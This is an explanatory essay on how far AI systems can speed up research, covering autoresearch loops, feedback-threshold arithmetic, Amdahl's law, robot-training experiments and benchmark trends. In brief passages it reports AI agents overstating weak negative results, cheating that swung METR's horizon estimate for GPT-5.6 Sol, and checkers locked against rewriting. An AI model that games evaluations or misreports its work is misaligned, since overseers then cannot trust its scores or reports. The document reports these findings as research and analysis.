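The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how much the starting point matters. So far, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the full speed-up took about 5,600 hours. METR then let six AI models continue from an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, but the models made only small contributions.

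In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it will pick a lot from a fresh tree and very little from one that people have already picked. An agent's success on neglected code is therefore a poor guide to how much it can improve a leading laboratory's best code.

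OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the 81-page safety and capability report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this.

They also list a project on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Its agents worked in parallel on how to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one, a problem people may face when they supervise systems more capable than themselves. The project's developers reported that the agents got better results than humans in a limited comparison. However, the agents had an automatic score to improve, which much of alignment research lacks.

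### Why loops settle on small refinements

A loop that keeps only the changes that improve the score can miss a better design. Suppose that training a larger model lowers the score, and so does updating the weights in smaller steps, but doing both raises it substantially. A loop that tests one change at a time will reject each change and never try the combination.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent through about 100 experiments over ten weeks. The agent tried to improve an unusual design for an image-recognition model, using the same rule to decide whether to keep each change. One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on the CIFAR-10 images, and dozens of later experiments added almost nothing.

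Progress resumed after people gave the agent access to research papers, though they changed other parts of its instructions at about the same time. When they later told it to attempt bolder ideas and listed five possible directions, it tried versions of all five. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the keep-or-discard rule, and the rest to its tendency to avoid risks after bold ideas had failed and to stick to familiar research. They observed only one agent on one problem, so they can't separate these causes with much confidence.

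Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. Their early loop for controlling a simulated four-legged robot kept refining its current best design. Their new system had to write down, before each experiment, what it expected and what result would prove it wrong, and it couldn't change this record afterwards. It rejected about three quarters of its own hypotheses and didn't drift towards small refinements. The researchers didn't run the old loop alongside it, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the improvement came from the written predictions.

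### Research without a score

In most of these studies, people had already chosen the question and the measure of success. In their own work, researchers often have to decide what to study, what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach.

Kirgis and colleagues tested these skills by giving an agent the central question of an unpublished research paper, so the agent couldn't find the answer online. The researchers who wrote the paper had spent months on the same question, and they reviewed the agent's work as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

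Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two such questions. For each, they had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, additional GPU credits and web access. They did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents understood the questions and began with ideas much like those in the original research. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

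Better checking alone wouldn't have fixed these papers. The agents asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. But the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments, which left the basic faults in place.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI agent had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, though newer models may do better.

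Acceptance by anonymous reviewers would be weaker evidence of research ability than it sounds. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can announce the acceptance without mentioning the rejections.

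*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found the strongest evidence of self-improvement where the checkers were most reliable. It treats choosing what is worth studying as a separate problem that better checkers don't solve.

### The cost of experiments at scale

A five-minute run on one GPU costs about 29 cents at the rental price that Zhou and colleagues use. In their own campaign, they spent about $68 on each version of a small model that they evaluated. Shi and colleagues roughly estimate that one training run in their campaign used a thousand times the resources of a run with the tiny models typical of autoresearch.

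Higher costs also make results harder to trust. A researcher with a tiny model can repeat a run ten times and average out the random variation, but each repeat with a large model uses money that could have tested another idea.

Small experiments can't fully replace large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. This suggests that some improvements help mainly at large scale, so an overnight search on a tiny model would miss them.

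Faster thinking would save little time in such campaigns. The Athanor agents spent 3.6% of their time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish. If they had reasoned instantly but made the same choices, the 104-hour campaign would have ended less than four hours sooner. A more capable agent could still save a lot of time by choosing experiments that make others unnecessary.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

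Better AI systems can help to find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems. Almost any useful technology has some feedback of this kind, so the important question is how strong it is. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would cause a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stop growing. Their basic condition is

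*r* × *u* × *c* > 1

- *r* is the return to research, the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows a 1% rise in research effort. They estimate it at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- *u* is the rise in research productivity for each extra point of AI capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.
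- *c* measures how much algorithmic efficiency raises capability. They put it at 6.5, which means that a 1% rise in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index.

With *r* = 1 and *c* = 6.5, *u* must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that *u* has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to reach that point.

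If people make algorithms 1% more efficient, capability rises by 0.065 points, which raises research productivity by 0.065 × 9%, or about 0.59%. The extra research eventually makes algorithms another 0.59% more efficient. The next two rounds add 0.34% and 0.20%, and the total approaches 2.4%, so the feedback more than doubles the original improvement before dying out. If *u* were above 15% instead of 9%, each round would add more than the one before.

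The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. The table shows how the threshold changes with this estimate, and with a hypothetical case in which research effort grows faster.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | *u* needed for acceleration |
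|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

With the tenfold estimate, the current 9% would already be enough. But research effort may be growing faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A METR (2026) note by two of the paper's authors calls the calibration "very loose" and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

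The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic put the figure at about 4 times for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures are self-reported and hard to compare, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the upward trend clear.

An acceleration could still stop early if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts the total by only half, so further progress depends on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations because some algorithms are easier to test than others. They also think progress could accelerate in easily checked work, such as programming and parts of mathematics, without accelerating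 similarly in the wider economy.

The calculation leaves out another kind of feedback, in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more computing. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to be slower. To improve their estimate, they ask AI companies to publish their split of research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. They found no public data on how much any laboratory spends running AI models for its own research.

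## Where trials are slow, costly or must happen in order

Making more attempts at once saves time only on the part of a task that several workers can share. *Amdahl's law*, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the maximum time saved.

### The limit on parallel work

Let *f* be the share of a task that workers can divide equally among themselves, while the rest must happen in order. Compared with one worker, *n* workers finish the task faster by a factor of

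speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

As a share of the original time, the steps that must happen in order take 1 − *f*, and the work shared among *n* workers takes *f*/*n*. Adding workers shrinks *f*/*n* towards zero but doesn't change 1 − *f*, so the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − *f*).

| Share that workers can divide | 10 workers | 100 workers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
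| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

This law explains why, in the earlier example, a million copies learned a skill only 20 times as fast as one learner.

The law also applies when only part of a project speeds up. Suppose a biology project takes 100 days, with 40 spent on planning and analysis and 60 spent waiting for cells to grow. An AI system that did all the planning and analysis instantly would still need the 60 days, so the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

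*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that Amdahl's law assumes identical workers and a fixed split between work that can be shared and work that must be done in order. The law also leaves out the time workers spend coordinating. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) corrects for this by replacing *f*/*n* with *f*/(*nE*), where *E* is the efficiency with which AI agents work together. If ten agents can share 90% of a task but work at 50% efficiency, the speed-up falls from 5.3 times to 3.6 times.

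Extra workers can also take on more tasks instead of finishing one task sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites this idea, known as Gustafson's law, as the counterpoint to Amdahl's law. A laboratory with ten times as many robots could study ten diseases at once, even if each project took as long as before.

Better organisation can sometimes let workers divide more of a task. But *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems are inherently serial, including some that involve physical systems or a series of decisions. If each decision changes the situation for the next one, a second worker can't start on later decisions until the earlier ones are made.

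### Robots that run their own trials

Robots face these limits because each trial takes real time. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares physical trials with digital ones. Software can often start each test from a fresh copy, but a person or another program has to reset a robot's workspace. Each trial also adds wear to the robot, and restoring an earlier version of its software doesn't repair an object it has broken. As grippers wear and sensors lose their calibration, a method that worked last month may fail.

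Checking whether a trial succeeded is also harder. A software test defines success exactly, but an instruction to a robot usually doesn't. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives the example of how far a drawer must open.

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, automated much of this work. The researchers, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, set up eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent. With some help from people, the agents first prepared each task:

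1. They wrote a checker. People recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, and an agent wrote a program to tell them apart. To check whether a zip tie is fastened, for instance, the program uses two cameras to see whether the strap passes through the head.
2. They wrote a reset program, which puts the objects back after each trial. It often sets up the scene just before the hardest step, so that the robot spends its time practising that step.
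3. They set safety limits. A trial ends if the robot moves outside a permitted range. The gripper also has a maximum force, so a badly aimed attempt stalls instead of damaging something.

The agents couldn't change these programs afterwards, so they couldn't improve the score by rewriting the checker. They then read research papers, edited the code that trained or controlled the robots, ran trials and kept the changes that worked. They shared their code through Git, a common system for tracking software versions, and copied successful changes from one another.

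On a task that involved putting pins into 4-millimetre holes, the most useful idea was to keep the robot's movements closer to those in recorded demonstrations, which raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later refinements added about one point each.

The robots in *ENPIRE* reached a 99% success rate on several tasks, but the project page shows that this figure allows up to eight tries. If the tries were independent, a 44% success rate per try would be enough to reach 99%. The robot could respond to its previous failure, so the tries weren't independent, and the figure also measures how well it recovers from mistakes. Recovery is useful when sorting pins, but not in a task where the first mistake ruins the part.

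In the Push-T task, a robot must push a T-shaped block into a target position. Xiao and colleagues tested three coding agents on it, using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed with a real robot. Friction and the movement of objects vary between real trials, so it is harder to tell whether a change has helped.

### What eight robots gained

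Using more robots saved time on both tasks that the researchers measured.

| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 2.5 |
| Pin insertion | over 90 minutes | about 40 minutes | 2.3 |

A speed-up of 2.5 with eight robots fits Amdahl's law if about 69% of the work can be done in parallel. The maximum speed-up would then be about 3.2, so Push-T would take at least about 1.6 hours however many robots were used.

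This fit is only an illustration. With the same *f*, four robots should take 2.4 hours, but Techzine's *AI agents take over robot training at Nvidia* reports about three. Fitting the law to the times for one and four robots instead gives an *f* of 0.53 and a minimum of 2.3 hours, but eight robots took less time than that.

The times also can't show whether the robots lost time to steps that must happen in order or to poor coordination. If the robots could share 90% of the work but did that part at only 37.5% efficiency, eight of them would again be 2.5 times as fast as one. In that case, better coordination could make them much faster.

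There is some evidence of poor coordination between agents that each run a robot. As Xiao and colleagues added robots, each robot was idle more of the time while its agent read and summarised the other agents' work. Token use per minute grew roughly in line with the number of robots up to four, then rose sharply at eight.

Finishing sooner therefore took many more robot-hours and tokens. On Push-T, eight robots working for two hours used 16 robot-hours, compared with five for a single robot. On pin insertion, tokens used per minute rose more than eightfold, so total token use was at least roughly 3.6 times as high.

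After the pin task, the agents wrote a summary of what they had learned, which helped agents reach a high success rate at inserting graphics cards into a computer. Reusing lessons in this way is useful when physical trials are slow, because it can shorten the next set of trials.

### Automated laboratories

Chemists were automating experiments before language models could write useful code. Xiao and colleagues cite the example of a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool, which Burger and colleagues described in 2020. The robot moved between instruments in a laboratory and mixed ingredients for catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen from water. A search program used the results to choose the next mixtures.

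The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, and found mixtures six times as active as the first ones. For comparison, the simplest automated research loop described earlier can run 288 five-minute experiments a day on one machine. Automation can make some laboratory work fast enough for large-scale trial and error.

The chemistry suited this approach because each experiment was small and had a clear measurement. People had chosen the ingredients, equipment and goal. Xiao and colleagues point out that earlier robot scientists worked with fixed equipment and, unlike ENPIRE's agents, never wrote their own tools.

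A robot that handles samples faster can't make cells grow faster. If a culture needs three weeks to grow, a laboratory can grow thousands at once, but an experiment that depends on the result still has to wait three weeks.

### Moving trials into simulation

When trials are slow, researchers usually run most of them in a *simulator*, a program that calculates what would happen in the real world. Simulated robots can practise in parallel, and they don't break anything when they fail. Xiao and colleagues mention an earlier project that ran thousands of simulated trials a minute. At two minutes per trial, a real robot would need 33 hours to run one thousand.

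Developers have long trained robots to walk in simulation, and they now use it for more delicate work. Docca's NVIDIA article *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) gives the examples of aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small components.

Even a poor simulator can save many real trials. Suppose 1% of proposed changes to a robot's program work, and a simulator passes 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones. About one in 12 of the changes that pass will work on the real robot, so a developer needs about 12 real trials per successful change instead of 100.

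The saving disappears if the simulator leaves out something important. A simulator that doesn't model how cloth wrinkles may reject every good way of folding a towel. It may also accept methods that work only because of an error in its physics, and a search through many simulated attempts tends to find such errors, as it does with any flawed checker.

Real trials can correct some of these errors. Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, had a coding agent develop general robot skills in a simulator and then adapt them to a real robot. After each real trial, the agent worked like this:

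1. It ran the same program in the simulator and compared the results.
2. If the simulator had missed something that mattered, the agent corrected it.
3. It proposed several explanations for any failure and wrote a repair for each.
4. It tested the repairs in the corrected simulator and chose what to try on the real robot next.

So each real trial supported many simulated ones. The agent had five real trials per task, which took about ten minutes of robot time, and a person reset the scene between trials. The researchers then tested the robot ten times on each of three tasks: putting plates into a box, folding a towel, and scanning and packing two objects.

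| Method | Real trials before the test | Successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation in simulation only | 0 | 2 |
| Improvement through real trials only | 5 per task | 3 |
| SimEX | 5 per task | 26 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the second method, a version of ENPIRE that Hu and colleagues rebuilt for this test, because ENPIRE relies on long series of automatic trials and five trials give it little to learn from. Still, the result shows how much more an agent can learn from a few real trials when it has a simulator.

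Hu and colleagues separated the effects of the two stages in a larger experiment, using a second simulator in place of the real robot, which allowed many more tests. On seven scanning tasks, agents that practised in the first simulator but repaired their programs without it succeeded 58% of the time. Agents that also used it during repairs succeeded 85% of the time. Both groups had the same number of trials in the second simulator.

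Genewein and colleagues note that wherever good simulators exist, or AI systems can help build them, developers can produce more practice data by using more computing power. This is easiest in fields where people know the rules well enough to program them. Nobody has an equally reliable simulator of a whole human body or a national economy, and building a better one would require results from the slow trials it is meant to replace.

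### Failures that nobody can undo

Trial and error is a poor method when a failed attempt does lasting harm. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, brings a benefit *B* when it succeeds and does damage *L* when it fails, its average benefit exceeds its average damage only if

*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

A software experiment that could save $1,000 and costs $1 if it fails is worth running if its chance of success is just over 0.1%. A business decision that could earn $1 million but lose $100 million needs a chance of success above 99%. This calculation leaves out what a failure teaches, which could be valuable if many later AI instances use the lesson. But in surgery and other decisions that affect people's lives, it would be wrong to accept an avoidable death for the sake of what it teaches.

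Making many attempts is dangerous when a single failure could cause a disaster. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing one, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one. The same arithmetic makes 100 attempts at a proof useful, because only one has to succeed and the failures do no harm.

ENPIRE's limit on gripping force is one way to make more failures harmless. Surgeons can likewise practise on models, and companies can try a new product in one town before selling it everywhere. These methods help only as far as the trial resembles the real task, and some decisions, such as merging two companies or going to war, can't be tested on a small scale first.

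Some decisions are also hard to learn from because nobody can repeat them under the same conditions. If a company changes its strategy and its profits rise, the new strategy may have worked, or the whole market may have grown. A second company that made the same choice would have different staff, customers and rivals. Policy researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by introducing a policy in randomly chosen places, but they can't do that with a constitution or an interest rate that applies to the whole country.

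Even when researchers can repeat a treatment, they need many cases to detect a small difference. Suppose a new surgical technique lowers the rate of complications from 5% to 4%. A trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual threshold for statistical significance. One hospital with 1,000 suitable patients a year would need more than 13 years to treat that many, while 100 such hospitals could do it in seven weeks.

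Sharing experience can help an AI system with slow or risky tasks, even when it makes no reckless attempts. A system could learn from the records of all the operations surgeons already perform, whereas each surgeon sees only a small share of them. But these records provide less information than free experimentation would, because surgeons choose treatments to suit their patients. If they use a technique mainly on the sickest patients, it may look worse than it is.

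### Results that take years

The longer each result takes to arrive, the fewer rounds of learning fit into a project. The table shows how many rounds fit into ten years if each must wait for the previous one's result.

| Time until the result | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 1 million |
| 1 day | about 3,650 |
| 3 months | 40 |
| 5 years | 2 |

A researcher can test many ideas in each round, but parallel trials are a poor substitute for successive ones because they can't build on the best result so far. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, going from a thousand parallel attempts to a million raises the expected best result by only about 1.6 standard deviations.

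Researchers often shorten the wait by measuring an early sign of the final result, such as whether a tumour shrinks rather than how long the patient lives. If the early sign has a correlation of 0.5 with the final result and researchers use it to pick the best of 1,000 treatments, the final result of their pick will be on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, under the bell-curve assumption. If they waited and picked by the final result, the average would be 3.2.

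Judging treatments by an early sign, such as tumour shrinkage, can still be better than waiting for the final result. If the sign appears after three months and the final result takes five years, researchers can complete 20 rounds in the time that one would otherwise take. But as they select more strongly for the early sign, it may become less correlated with the final result. After several rounds, they may have treatments that shrink tumours very well but don't help patients live longer.

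On these tasks, AI systems lose the advantage they gain elsewhere from making attempts quickly. They aren't at a special disadvantage, because people have to wait just as long for results. Any remaining lead has to come from better judgement about what to try, or from learning more from results that people have already collected.

### Which tasks AI should affect most

In the 2023 forecast that produced the estimate of a million copies, Steinhardt listed three conditions for the tasks that a language model of 2030 would affect most:

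- The task depends on skills at which the model is strong compared with people.
- The model needs no outside data except what it can collect quickly and easily, without expensive physical experiments.
- The task divides into parts that the model can do reliably, or it has a clear automatic measure of success.

Steinhardt thought that mathematics research would easily meet all three conditions and that much of machine-learning research would too. He expected AI systems to learn physical work more slowly, because data from the physical world costs much more to collect and people have evolved to be good at such work. He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model could assemble a scale replica of a Ferrari by itself in 2030.

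ENPIRE suggests that developers can sometimes make a task suitable for rapid trial and error. Automatic resets and checks made it much easier to collect data on several tabletop tasks, although people had to help with the setup. It is harder to see how similar engineering could shorten a five-year medical trial.

More capable AI systems may need fewer trials. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such systems may propose better hypotheses and search more efficiently, which would offset some of the rising cost of research. For example, a biologist who understands why a drug failed can rule out many similar drugs without testing them.

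In the scanning tasks, Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with the stronger GPT-6 Astra and kept the same number of trials on the target robot. The success rate rose from 67% to 82%, but both models scored 55% when they couldn't use the simulator during repairs. The stronger model seems to have been better at using simulated tests, with no sign in this comparison that it learned more from the target trials alone. The target robot was itself simulated, so the result may not hold for real robots.

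When each trial is slow, needing fewer of them can save a lot of time. A project that needs 20 successive experiments of three months each takes five years, while a system that chose its experiments well enough to need only five would finish in 15 months. But even a system that needed just one experiment would have to wait three months. Genewein and colleagues expect digital researchers to keep waiting for experiments however fast they think, and they note that work such as manufacturing better AI chips can't speed up indefinitely.

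## How fast AI systems have improved, and on which tasks

If trial and error drives AI progress, AI systems should have improved fastest on tasks where feedback is quick, inexpensive and accurate. The record to late 2026 mostly fits this. But AI systems have also become good at some tasks where results can't be checked exactly, and other causes could explain much of the pattern.

### Scores on different kinds of task

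FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Each problem has a known answer, so checking a solution takes almost no time. The best AI system solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve every game. The best AI score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% that September.

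Progress on ordinary research looks slower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. The tasks range from code, which a program can test, to analysis and communication, which a person usually has to judge.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new results from METR, including on a task that depends entirely on expert judgement, designing new tests for AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the METR researchers who rated the designs considered none of them useful, but the newest models came much closer than those of a year before.

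| Task | Feedback | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Known answers | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Rules of a game | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours | Mixed | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours | Mixed | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
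| Designing tests of AI systems | Expert judgement | "clearly below the bar" (late 2025) | "borderline above the bar" (November 2026) |

Improvements in success rates that start at different levels are easier to compare as *odds*, the number of successes per failure. On Tier 4, the odds rose more than 700-fold in fourteen months, from about 1 success per 19 failures to about 41 successes per failure. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, they rose 2.9-fold in seven months, a rate that would give about an eightfold rise in fourteen.

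Errors in the benchmark explain little of the rise on Tier 4. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, which fixed errors in 42% of problems across the whole benchmark and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Even if 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the first score would have been only about 9% on the remaining problems, and the odds of a correct answer would still have risen more than 400-fold.

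The spread of difficulty may matter more. When problems are nearly equal in difficulty, models become able to solve them all at about the same time, so the score rises quickly. The same improvement in ability raises the score much less when tasks range from trivial to impossible. OpenAI's tasks come from real work and probably vary more in difficulty than Epoch AI's problems, so the gap in how fast AI improved on them may be smaller than the odds suggest.

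Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its task. The 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Comparing the 99.9% with the score from March would therefore miscount the effect of changing the harness as six months of progress.

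### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon makes different tasks easier to compare, because it measures difficulty by how long a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

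A long task in METR's sense is like repairing a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could share them. A model therefore can't reach a long time horizon just by doing many short tasks at once.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
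| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the first three values in the table may be slightly too high. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are about four months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calculated 4.2 months from the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

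METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version take people eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

A simplified example shows how much a few long tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon. Suppose all 31 take exactly eight hours, *b* is 1, and only these tasks determine the horizon. A model that solves 21 of them has a horizon of about 17 hours. Solving 25 raises it to 33 hours, and solving 29 raises it to 116. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.

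The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same number.

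If METR happened to hire more skilled people for harder tasks, that could also bias the growth rate, because those tasks would take an average professional longer than the records suggest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Doubling an AI system's time horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because the time horizons of leading models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

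Models may also improve faster on METR's tasks than on similar work elsewhere. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the tasks 1.5 to 3.5 hours long are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering. Developers deliberately train models on both. This training improves real skills, but the horizon may be a weaker guide to performance on tasks that developers haven't trained for.

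### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same measure to existing benchmarks in other fields. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, horizons were roughly one to three hours and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

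The slow progress in driving fits the argument, since trials on public roads take real time and mistakes can kill people. But driving is only one kind of robotics, and one company's system may not represent the field. Robots have quickly learned particular tasks in experiments such as ENPIRE, but a single experiment can't show how fast the whole field is improving.

Computer use shows why the rate of improvement and the level of skill need separate explanations. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that on the original OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. A program can check many such tasks, for example by testing whether a file has the right contents. Good feedback like this can speed up progress, but we can't infer from it how far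 behind people a model starts.

Cybersecurity tasks give quick and fairly exact feedback, because an attack on a practice system either reaches its target or fails. AISI's May 2026 results on these tasks were above the earlier trend.

AI systems have also done unusually well on large software projects with precise specifications. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run), each of which would take a person weeks or months to write. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours each, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably.

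METR's November 2026 update extended the comparison to longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at programming. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, partly because the researchers first need a trustworthy measure.

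### From benchmarks to real work

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have exact criteria for success. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. For example, software can pass its tests and still be too badly organised for other programmers to use.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap makes forecasts based on benchmarks much too optimistic. He estimates from company data that AI agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolating from METR's measurements would give a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure.

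Part of this gap comes from how the two measures count human time. METR times people who are new to a project, while a specialist who knows it may work up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a full tenfold difference would reduce the gap from 33 times to about three. Many specialists are probably less than ten times as fast, so the true gap may be between three and 33 times.

The 80% standard also makes the real-world figure look very low. OpenAI's agents complete almost half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, but they reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. We would expect this if real tasks of every length include some that are easy for AI systems and some that are nearly impossible. In that case, better models can complete many more long tasks while the 80% horizon hardly changes.

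OpenAI's results for different kinds of work don't closely track the quality of feedback. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* lists several of these results along with the figures OpenAI highlights.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
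| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

The agents did far better at communication than at coding, even though a program can test code much more exactly than it can judge a message to colleagues. The most likely reason is that many of the messages were easy to write, while the code had to work inside a large existing system. These figures also cover only one period, so they don't show how fast the agents improved. To test the argument properly, OpenAI would have to compare rates of improvement on tasks of similar difficulty.

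### More code without many more products

Programming should benefit more than most work from rapid feedback. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't, before and after the adoption.

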